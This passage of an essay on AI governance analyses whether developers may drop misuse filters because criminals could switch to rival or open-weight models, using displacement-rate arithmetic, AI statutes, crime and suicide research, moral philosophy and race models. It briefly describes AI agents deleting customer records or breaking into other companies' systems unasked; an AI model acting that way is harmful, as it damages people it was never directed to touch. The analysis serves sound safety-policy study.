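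Counting only the risk from a developer's own undertaking is open to a serious objection. If A's filter sent every criminal to a more dangerous model, the law would require a safeguard that left the public worse off. A court might well try to avoid this result, and could rely on *Marshall v Gotham*, where Lord Reid took into account the limited protection that the precautions would have given. But he was considering protection against a danger in the defendant's own mine, and in none of the section 3 cases above did the court subtract the harm done through an independent competitor.

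The futility argument would therefore probably fail as a complete defence, but a court might accept it as a reason to give a safeguard less weight. The developer would need good evidence of where refused users go and what they manage to do there. In the withdrawn document, HSE told inspectors to expect firms to adopt measures that looked reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty was large or the worst case could kill many people. Both conditions would often hold for a weapons filter.

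### Whether AI laws allow the comparison

Lawmakers can decide whether rivals' models should affect a developer's duties. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its own model's development, release or use. Comparison with other models helps determine which models this duty covers, because a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. So a developer that says its model can do no more than its strongest rival's is giving a reason for the duty to apply.

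Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code tells them to gather information from sources that may include market analyses, for example of what other models can do. OpenAI lists market analyses and "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for its own risk assessments. Such information can be a reason to take more care, for example if it shows that criminals are already misusing a similar model. The code does not appear to let a company treat the risk from its model as acceptable merely because a rival's model is just as dangerous.

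The code does accept the futility argument for theft. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he could download. The exemption is narrow, because it does not cover a model that merely equals the downloadable one, and it does not remove the need for other safeguards, such as filters. The difficult case is a model that is worse than the downloadable one at most tasks but better at biology, because a thief might gain a great deal by stealing it.

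California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually known as SB 53, deals with the comparison more directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that what a developer does with its own frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes information only if it is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Foundation models are the broad class of general-purpose AI models that includes frontier models.

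A developer in California can therefore point to a library book that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's chatbot. Copying the chatbot's answer onto a public website may create a loophole, because the website is then arguably the source. The exclusion covers only information, so it would not help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack by itself.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a similar distinction for biological and chemical weapons. It compares a model with the 2021 baseline, which a rival's release cannot change, and with public information and search engines. A competitor's model affects the second comparison only if its answers appear in public sources.

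The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 came closer to an open-ended test. It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer could have argued that a risk was reasonable because a rival had already created it. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act close to California's law, apparently including that law's definition of catastrophic risk.

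Neither state's law settles how much safety a developer must provide. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to them. It seems a company could still publish a framework with a clause like OpenAI's and lower its safeguards under that clause, even if it could not use a rival's chatbot to argue that its own model posed no catastrophic risk.

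## How much of a safeguard's benefit a rival's model removes

If a court or regulator did judge a safeguard by its effect on total risk, despite the legal objections, a developer could subtract from the safeguard's benefit the harm that would happen anyway through a rival's model. That amount depends on how many criminals switch to the rival's model and what they manage to do with it, so it would not be enough to say that they can switch.

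### The displacement rate

The displacement rate, d, is the share of the harm blocked by a safeguard that happens anyway through another model or route. It is 0 if none of the harm moves and 1 if all of it does. The benefit that remains is

net benefit = reduction in own-undertaking risk × (1 − d)

As before, the developer must keep the safeguard if it costs less than the disproportion factor times this benefit.

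A filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks might prevent £50 million of harm a year through the developer's own model and cost £60 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 5, the ceiling on cost is five times the net benefit. If none of the harm moves to a rival's model, the ceiling is £250 million, so the developer must have the filter. If half of it moves, the net benefit is £25 million and the ceiling is £125 million, so the developer must still have the filter. If nine tenths moves, the net benefit is £5 million and the ceiling is £25 million, so the developer may leave the filter out.

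The filter breaks even when 76% of the harm it would prevent would happen anyway. At that rate its net benefit is £12 million, and five times that equals its cost of £60 million. A developer that proved that 70% of the harm would happen anyway would therefore still need the filter. In general, the break-even rate is 1 − cost ÷ (factor × reduction in risk from the developer's own undertaking), where the factor here is five.

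| Disproportion factor | Ceiling if d = 0 | Ceiling if d = 0.5 | Ceiling if d = 0.9 | Break-even d for a £60 million filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 million | £25 million | £5 million | None (never required) |
| 2 | £100 million | £50 million | £10 million | 0.40 |
| 5 | £250 million | £125 million | £25 million | 0.76 |
| 10 | £500 million | £250 million | £50 million | 0.88 |

The break-even rate depends heavily on the choice of factor, and also on the safeguard's cost. HSE expects higher factors for greater risks, so a developer whose model could contribute to a catastrophe would probably be near the bottom of the table. If the developer could get the same protection for £10 million, the rate at a factor of 5 would rise to 0.96.

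The rate, d, measures harm rather than the number of people who switch. If 90 of every 100 refused criminals switch to a rival's model, but that model is so much weaker that each does only a third of the damage they would have done otherwise, d is 0.3. It can be above 1 if the rival's model makes the attackers more dangerous, or below 0 if a refusal also deters people from other crimes. The formula leaves out indirect benefits, such as a rival copying the filter.

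### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody seems to have measured d for a safeguard on a frontier model, so a developer would have to estimate it. The same error in d changes the net benefit by a larger proportion when d is high. If d is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the filter's net benefit falls by a ninth, from £45 million to £40 million. If d is 0.95 instead of 0.85, it falls by two thirds, from £7.5 million to £2.5 million. A developer that estimates d at "about 90%" therefore knows the benefit much less precisely than that figure suggests.

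At a rate of exactly 0.9, the filter costs 12 times its net benefit, which is 2.4 times the ceiling set by a factor of 5. Under HSE's checklist, this would not be a compelling reason to refuse the filter if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three. The cost would exceed three times the ceiling only if the rate were above 0.92.

The developer could avoid this extra margin by starting from cautious inputs, which HSE expects it to justify. A cautious displacement rate is a low one, so if the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.6 to 0.95, the developer should use 0.6. The net benefit is then £20 million and the ceiling is £100 million, so the developer has to keep the filter.

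A less cautious approach is to use the average rate. If there is a 60% chance that the rate is 0.95 and a 40% chance that it is 0.4, the average is 0.73 and the ceiling is £67.5 million. The developer must still pay for the filter, though it would not have to if the rate were 0.95, the most likely value.

### What makes people switch

Police have long worried that making one street harder to rob will send robbers to another. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, whether this happens depends largely on how motivated the offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and what opportunities are nearby. All three factors have counterparts in AI.

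A teenager who asks a popular chatbot for malware may give up when it refuses. He may not know that open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) exist, or how to run one. A professional criminal probably knows both. The same filter could therefore have a low displacement rate for novices and a high one for experts.

Switching also takes effort. The best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, although Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Price is not much of an obstacle. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with one of Anthropic's closed models. It estimated that a run of the same length would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model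 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Fear of detection gives a refused criminal a reason to switch to an open-weight model, which raises d. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor and ban users, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may have nobody watching. The most cautious criminals, though, may already have been using the open-weight model. If so, the filter never blocked their harm, and the £50 million should not include it.

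The people a filter stops had chosen the monitored model even though others were available. Some chose it for convenience and may well switch. Others needed something that only that model could do. A developer that looks only at what a rival's model is supposed to offer, and not at why its own misusers weren't already using it, will probably overestimate how much of the filter's benefit the rival's model removes.

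### How far behind open-weight models are

The rival's model also has to be good enough. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones suited to technical people with little security experience to ones suited to experts with at least ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

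AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a small set of such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

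Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old OpenAI model overall and to a four-month-old Anthropic model on cyber tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. That was 8 points on its index of general ability, which combines many tests, or about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

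| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall ability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's figure for the cyber gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability has grown slightly from about three months in October 2025.

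Users refused by the most capable model therefore have no equally capable open-weight model to move to for several months. Suppose d is 0.2 for the first six months and 0.9 after a comparable open-weight model appears. In each half of the year, the filter costs £30 million and blocks £25 million of harm. The net benefit in the first half is £20 million, so the ceiling is £100 million and the filter is required. In the second half, the net benefit is £2.5 million and the ceiling is £12.5 million, so the developer could switch the filter off. It could not use the second half to excuse having no filter in the first. By the second half, it would probably also have released a newer model, which would need a filter for the same reason.

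Some of the harm the filter delays will never happen. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. If a software company repairs a flaw in those six months, an attacker who gets a good enough model in the seventh can't exploit that flaw.

### When a weaker model is good enough

A lag in months doesn't convert directly into a displacement rate, because a model can trail the frontier and still be good enough for a particular crime. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A filter on a closed model would do little to stop anyone able to use GLM-5.3 from creating this kind of attack.

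For harder attacks, the difference can be very large. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has since released the weights. In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious result lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

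The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison shows roughly what those models would offer an attacker if their developers dropped those safeguards. This makes it especially useful for estimating d. But the evaluation was preliminary and used few tests, and Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

The displacement rate should therefore give the most weight to the attacks that do the most harm. Suppose attacks that only the best models can carry out cause £40 million of the £50 million in harm, and only a tenth of that would move to a rival's model. Simple attacks cause the other £10 million, and 95% of that would move. The harm that moves is £4 million plus £9.5 million, or £13.5 million, so d is 0.27. If the simple attacks did £40 million of the harm and the hard ones £10 million, d would be 0.78, just enough to excuse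 the developer from adding the £60 million filter at a factor of 5.

All these tests concern cyberattacks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. A developer that wanted to drop a filter for biological weapons would need separate evidence about biology.

### How well rivals protect their models

A rival's model is often partly protected, though developers who make the futility argument usually describe it as unprotected. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's tests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing attacks without an openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such work either, and AISI's testers met little resistance from the open-weight models they used.

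CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the finding does not show that they would help anyone make a weapon. A developer that treated every answer as equivalent to one from its own model would overestimate d.

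These safeguards probably lower the displacement rate among novices who state their purpose openly and stop at the first refusal. They do much less against experts, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. It is therefore fair to call such a model "unprotected" against skilled attackers. For the same reason, CAISI treats its results as showing only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

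### What happened when crime became harder to commit

Researchers have tested for displacement in other fields, where they can count the crimes or deaths. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make specific crimes harder to commit. It found that displacement was the exception and that, when it occurred, it was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

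According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the evaluations checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. In 27% they found the opposite, a fall in crime among places or targets that the measure did not cover. Switching from one AI model to another is perhaps most like offenders changing their method, which the evaluations found in 11 of 49 checks, or 22%.

The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, large or small, so it is not an estimate of d. The evidence on how large the displacement was comes from only 13 of the studies, which looked at crime moving to other places. In those, displacement was on average smaller than the benefit, so d was below 1, but it could still have been above 0.76 in some of them.

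Cheque fraud in Sweden may be the best example for AI. New identification procedures greatly reduced it, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other likely crimes. Identity checks for access to a model's most dangerous abilities might work similarly, at least against people who commit fraud mainly because it is easy.

*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering medium-sized and large areas, also found that displacement was not common, which suggests that studies of neighbouring streets did not miss many criminals who went further away. A more serious problem is that some displacement goes unrecorded, because offenders may move to places that keep no data or to crimes that victims seldom report. The problem is worse for AI developers, who can see that a user stopped asking but not whether he downloaded another model.

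### The removal of poisonous gas from British homes

British homes used to burn coal gas, which contained carbon monoxide and was a common means of suicide. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, analysed suicide rates from 1960 to 1971 in England and Wales and in Scotland. As the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell during the 1960s, gas suicides fell markedly in every age and sex group.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reports that gas suicides in England and Wales fell by about 85%, and all suicides by 33%, between 1962–63 and 1970–71. On its figures, gas accounted for about 43% of suicides at the start. If nobody had switched to another method, and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by about 36%. The actual fall of 33% implies a displacement rate of less than 0.1.

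That estimate is too simple, because some people probably did switch to other methods. Kreitman himself reported that suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, although *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* is one of several accounts in which they did not increase to compensate. However, Kreitman and Platt found in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* that suicides by other methods closely followed unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88. Unemployment rose during the 1960s, so part of the increase might have happened even if the gas had stayed poisonous.

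Results from other countries were mixed. Lim and colleagues found that suicides by other methods rose in eight places after the gas became safer. In the Netherlands, gas suicides almost disappeared but total suicides rose by 31%. But across 29 restrictions on different poisons, the fall in one method did not predict a rise in the others. Complete substitution would have given a slope of −1, and they found −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). They attribute most of the increases in other methods to unrelated trends.

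They also cite research on bridges that is closer to the situation of two AI developers, only one of which has a filter. Barriers reduced suicides by 86% at the bridges that had them, but suicides at sites without barriers rose by 44%, and the total across all sites fell by 28%. If these percentages describe the same group of sites, additional deaths at the unprotected sites offset about 40% of the deaths prevented at the protected bridges. With d at 0.4, the developer in the £50 million example would have to keep its filter at a factor of 5. At a factor of 2, it would break even exactly.

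*Suicide epidemics* examined the reverse case, using three periods in England and Wales and in Taiwan when a new method became more common. With men and women counted separately, total suicides rose in five of the six series, although other methods had been available all along. Similarly, a developer that releases an unfiltered model may add to the harm even if unfiltered models already exist.

### Determined attackers

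Much of this evidence does not apply to determined attackers. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that suicidal crises are usually short and that many people seem to prefer a particular method, so an obstacle may delay them until the danger has passed. A gang planning to extort money from a hospital may work for months and has no reason to care which model it uses.

Intent also matters in the suicide research. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that the effect of substitution depends on how strong the person's intent is and how lethal the alternative is. After South Korea banned a highly poisonous weedkiller, total suicides fell, but suicides by some other methods rose. *Paraquat Prohibition and Change in the Suicide Rate and Methods* suggests that people who had planned ahead may have deliberately chosen a substitute.

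Criminologists draw a similar distinction between career criminals and opportunists. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely to look for new targets and learn new skills. Displacement also becomes less likely as the distance to an unfamiliar place grows, but that helps little with AI, since open-weight models can be downloaded from anywhere. Even highly motivated offenders need time to find a new way of working, which reduces crime in the near term, though switching to a rival's chatbot might take only an afternoon.

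This matters because a few determined people may be responsible for most of the harm. Suppose a filter refuses 100 would-be attackers a year, and 90 of them give up. Those 90 would have caused £5 million of harm. The other ten would have caused £45 million, and they still cause nine tenths of that, £40.5 million, through a rival's model. So d is 40.5/50, or 0.81, and the developer may drop the £60 million filter at a factor of 5, even though the filter stopped nine attackers out of ten.

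The comparison of capabilities is therefore much better evidence about determined attackers than the studies of crime and suicide. These attackers will find the rival's model, but it may lack an ability they need. If only the protected model has that ability, the filter still prevents the harm, or at least delays it. If a free model is already good enough for their plan, the filter probably does very little to stop them, and a developer is right to say so.

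### Harm that nobody asked for

A person who wants to do harm can turn to another model if the first one refuses. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might delete a customer's records or break into another company's computers without anyone asking it to. If the developer prevents this, there is no refused user to look for another model that will do it.

A rival's release of an unsafe model would not have made OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face inevitable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from one of OpenAI's competitors, to help defend itself.

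Two developers with unsafe agents will cause more accidents than one, just as two airlines with badly maintained planes will have more crashes than one. The displacement rate is therefore close to 0 for safeguards that customers never notice, such as isolating a model from the internet during internal tests, and the futility argument barely applies to them.

The share of the benefit removed, d, can be higher if a safeguard drives customers away. Suppose a developer makes its agent ask permission before every risky step, and a fifth of the work moves to a rival whose agent causes accidents as often as the developer's used to. A fifth of the prevented harm then happens anyway, so d is 0.2. If the rival's agent had accidents twice as often, d would be 0.4. For d to reach 0.76, the developer would have to lose most of its customers, or lose some of them to a far more dangerous agent, and it would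 need evidence of either.

Many safeguards reduce both misuse and accidents. A monitoring system, for example, might catch criminals who misuse an agent as well as agents that go wrong by themselves. HSE requires a firm to count all the benefits of a measure, including reductions in risks other than the one that prompted it. Suppose the system prevents £30 million of misuse, nine tenths of which would move to a rival's model, and £20 million of accidents, none of which would. Its net benefit is £3 million plus £20 million, or £23 million, and at a factor of 5 the ceiling on its cost is £115 million. If the system costs £60 million, the developer has to keep it. If the developer applied the 90% rate for misuse to the whole £50 million, it would calculate a ceiling of £25 million and wrongly drop the system.

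## What happens when every developer makes the futility argument

The displacement rate holds the rival's behaviour fixed. But the rival may be leaving out its own safeguard because the first company has none. Both companies can have their figures right and still leave the public exposed to a risk they could have removed together with little sacrifice.

### Two developers with the same excuse

Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models, and each could add a weapons filter for £20 million a year. The total risk from the two models is £100 million a year if neither has a filter, £95 million if one does, and £10 million if both do. A single filter does little because most of the criminals it blocks use the other model. Once both companies have filters, those criminals have no easy alternative. The disproportion factor is 3.

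| Decision | Cost | Risk removed | Ceiling on cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds a filter while B has none | £20 million | £5 million | £15 million | Excused |
| B adds a filter when A already has one | £20 million | £85 million | £255 million | Required |
| A and B both add filters | £40 million | £90 million | £270 million | Required |

While neither company has a filter, A may leave its own out because it would cost £20 million and remove only £15 million of risk. B can make the same argument. But an inspector who looked at the two companies together would find them refusing to spend £40 million to remove £90 million of risk, which fails the test even with a factor of 1.

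If A adds its filter anyway, B loses its excuse, because B's filter would now remove £85 million of risk. Once B has added its filter, A could not remove its own, since that would bring the £85 million of risk back. So both companies can comply with no filters or with two, and the outcome may depend on whether one of them adds a filter first.

The excuse works only for some figures. If the filter cost less than £15 million, or the factor were above 4, A would have to add the filter even if B did not. With a factor of 10, for example, A's ceiling would be £50 million.

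More competitors make the problem worse. Suppose there are three companies, and the total risk falls from £100 million to £97 million with one filter, £94 million with two and £10 million with all three. The first two filters each reduce the risk by £3 million, which is only £9 million after applying the factor, so if one company adds a filter, the other two still have an excuse not to. A company has to add one only if both of the others already have.

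This reasoning assumes that the law counts total risk. Suppose it instead counts only the risk from each company's own undertaking, and A and B each cause half of the original £100 million. A's filter then removes £50 million of risk, which becomes £150 million after multiplying by the factor of three, so A needs the filter. The same applies to B. Judging each company by its own undertaking produces the better result for the public here, although it can look crude when criminals are free to switch between companies.

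### A baseline that moves

When a developer compares its model with those already on the market, the next developer's comparison will include that model too. Suppose every developer treats an increase of less than 10% in total risk as too small to matter, and each release raises it by 8%. Nine releases would roughly double the total risk and thirty would multiply it by about ten, even though each increase was below the 10% threshold.

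Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible company sets the industry's standard. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors.

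Other papers make the same criticism. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that against the second baseline, each model may look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could grow exponentially, and especially criticizes open-weight developers that compare a new release with their own previous one. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so an open release raises the baseline more or less permanently.

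*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) shows more precisely how this happens. It simulated a manufacturer that kept submitting updates to a diagnostic program. Each update made the program worse on one measure of accuracy and better on another by half as much, and the next update reversed the two. For example, one update might lose two points at detecting illness and gain one at clearing healthy patients, and the next might do the reverse, leaving the program a point worse at both. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, the program ended up significantly worse than the original. Rules that compared each update with every earlier approved version prevented this. The simulated updates were designed to cause the decline, so the results are evidence about the approval rules, not about how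 manufacturers behave.

The model a developer chooses for comparison also matters. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If railways get safer, the next railway has to be safer too. If a developer instead compares its model with the riskiest chatbot on the market, the release of an even riskier one lowers the standard it has to meet.

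The usual reply, that ignoring the alternatives overstates a model's effect, is correct. Suppose ten models could each help the same group carry out an attack that kills 100 people. Measured against a world without AI, each model adds 100 deaths, for a total of 1,000, but the group can only kill the 100 people once. Williams and colleagues themselves think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* accepts that comparing a new model with other available ones can be useful.

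A developer could reasonably make both comparisons. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario where nobody uses language models, then how much they add. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, the first estimate is fixed, so it can show how far the total risk has risen. The market comparison can then show how much of that rise one company could reverse. But neither comparison determines who has to act. In the example of A and B, a fixed baseline would show that the risk was far too high, but each company could still use the other as an excuse not to act.

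### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Moral philosophers have argued about this excuse for decades. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper on it, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but truthfully says that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could often give the same excuse.

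Glover accepts part of the excuse. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, he thinks an act that makes no difference is not wrong, but he objects that people claim to make no difference when they do. Saving one life matters just as much when millions of other people are in danger as when nobody else is, even if it feels less important. A's filter removes £5 million of risk, or nearly four deaths a year at the value HSE uses for its chemical plant. The filter's cost may be a reason to leave it out, but the other £95 million of risk is not.

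People also treat tiny shares of a harm as zero. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. Feeling guilty, they return a week later and each take one bean from each of the 100 bowls, so that no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a hundredth of the harm, and the same reasoning applies to developers that each add a little to the total risk.

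Refusing can also have side effects. The scientist could do something more useful, influence his colleagues, and campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that this won't always be enough, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects may influence nobody. A leading AI developer has more influence than that, and it could argue more credibly for a law requiring every developer to have a filter if it had one itself.

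Glover distrusts the simpler question "what if everyone did that?" A country that disarmed because it would be good if all countries disarmed might be destroyed by one that kept its weapons. Similarly, developer A cannot decide what to do just by imagining that every developer has a filter.

### Parfit's two answers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

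Parfit also discussed cases in which two people each do the best they can, given what the other is doing, and still end up with a poor result. A and B are in this position. The risk plus the cost of the filters totals £100 million with no filters, £115 million with one and £50 million with two, so while B has no filter, A makes the total worse by adding one. Parfit thought someone in A's position should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to do so if they can. A could announce that it will add a filter as soon as B agrees to add one too, which would cost A nothing unless B accepted.

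Parfit had changed his mind by 1988, when he wrote in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, that there is never any need to appeal to what people do together. On this view, two people might act wrongly together even though neither, given all the facts, acted wrongly individually. This is much closer to the futility argument, and a developer could fairly quote it.

It would not help the developer much, though, because Parfit also held that people should act on what they have reason to expect. If trying for the better result requires no sacrifice, even the slightest chance that enough others will try is reason enough. If it does require one, people have to weigh the sacrifice against that chance. A's filter is worth £15 million after the factor is applied if B stays unprotected, and £255 million if B has a filter too. A 1 in 40 chance that B will have one raises the average to £21 million,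 which is more than the filter costs. To justify going without a filter, A would therefore need to be almost certain that B will stay unprotected, and B's lack of a filter today doesn't show that.

Parfit also considered a case in which the two killers had agreed in advance to shoot. Each would then have acted wrongly by making it likely that the other would fire. Likewise, if A and B had agreed to leave out their filters, neither could blame the other.

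### A defence of counterfactual reasoning

William MacAskill defends this way of thinking in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He says that a charity worker who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of only one if her replacement would have saved nine. He applies the same reasoning to harm. Sophie, a graduate, could take a well-paid job as an engineer at a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she refuses, another engineer will do the job and the company will probably emit just as much carbon dioxide. MacAskill concludes that the emissions are no reason for her to turn the job down.

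An AI developer can't use this argument as easily. Sophie takes a job that another engineer would otherwise have had, whereas B's model stays on the market when A releases its own unfiltered one. MacAskill also relies on cases where the people Sophie might seem to harm are better off because she took the job. A company that saves £20 million by leaving out a filter and spends it on advertising has done nothing for the people its model endangers. MacAskill also declines to defend careers he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man, even if the money would go to charity.

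The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the replaceability argument, later became more cautious about it. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) says that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often finds no suitable substitute and leaves the position empty. It also warns against using the argument to ignore direct harm.

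MacAskill's basic point is still right. If every criminal A refused did the same damage with B's model, A's £20 million would protect nobody, and A could save more lives by spending it on something else. But a developer can't assume this and then keep the money.

### When two causes are each sufficient

Tort law, the part of civil law that compensates people for harm, has a case like that of the two killers. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Suppose two people carelessly start fires, each large enough to destroy a house, and the fires reach it together. Each person could say that the house would have burned down anyway, and under the usual test the owner would get nothing from either. The legal scholars Hart and Honoré, whom Parfit quotes, wrote that the test "must break down altogether" in such cases unless courts also ask whether an act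 was generally sufficient to cause the harm.

Williams and colleagues apply this to AI using an example about asbestos. A worker spends time at five mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him. Williams and colleagues say that courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

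The closest AI case would be a criminal who got instructions from both A's and B's models when either set would have been enough. More often, he would use only A's model when he could have used B's. B's model would then have played no part in the crime, and A would be relying on something that never happened. That is probably a weaker defence than pointing to a second fire that did reach the house.

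These rules cover only who caused the harm, and a victim who sues for negligence must also show that A was careless not to have a filter. A could still reply that a filter with so little effect was not worth its cost, much as companies in climate cases have argued that their emissions are too small to matter. But Williams and colleagues think a company is in more danger if it recognises a risk, adds a safeguard and then weakens it because of a competitor. It would struggle to claim later that it could not have foreseen the harm. A developer that used OpenAI's clause about rivals would be weakening a safeguard in this way, and would have announced it.

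### Models of a race

So far, A and B have only saved the cost of their filters by leaving them out. In a race they may also gain speed, so they have a reason to cut safety even if nothing excuses it.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known model of such a race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's level of safety. A company gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. *e* measures how much the companies dislike losing to each other.

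Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and A leads B by an amount *L*. If A chooses safety *s*, B can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *L*. B gains by doing so if *s* − *L* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which is what B gets by letting A win. This holds when *s* is above *L*/*e*, so A keeps its safety at *L*/*e*, or at 1 if *L*/*e* is larger. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of only 0.1, A chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The race is therefore much more dangerous when it is close, or when the companies hate to lose and *e* is high.

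A later model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), treats the race as a series of steps. Companies that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly. Those that ignore them move faster but may suffer a setback, which hurts only them. In a simplified version, companies A and B compete for a final prize of £100 million, and nothing else counts. If both are safe, they share the prize and get £50 million each. If only A is unsafe, it wins the whole prize unless it has a setback. With a 30% chance of a setback, A averages £70 million, so it cuts safety. B does the same, and they average £35 million each, less than if both had stayed safe.

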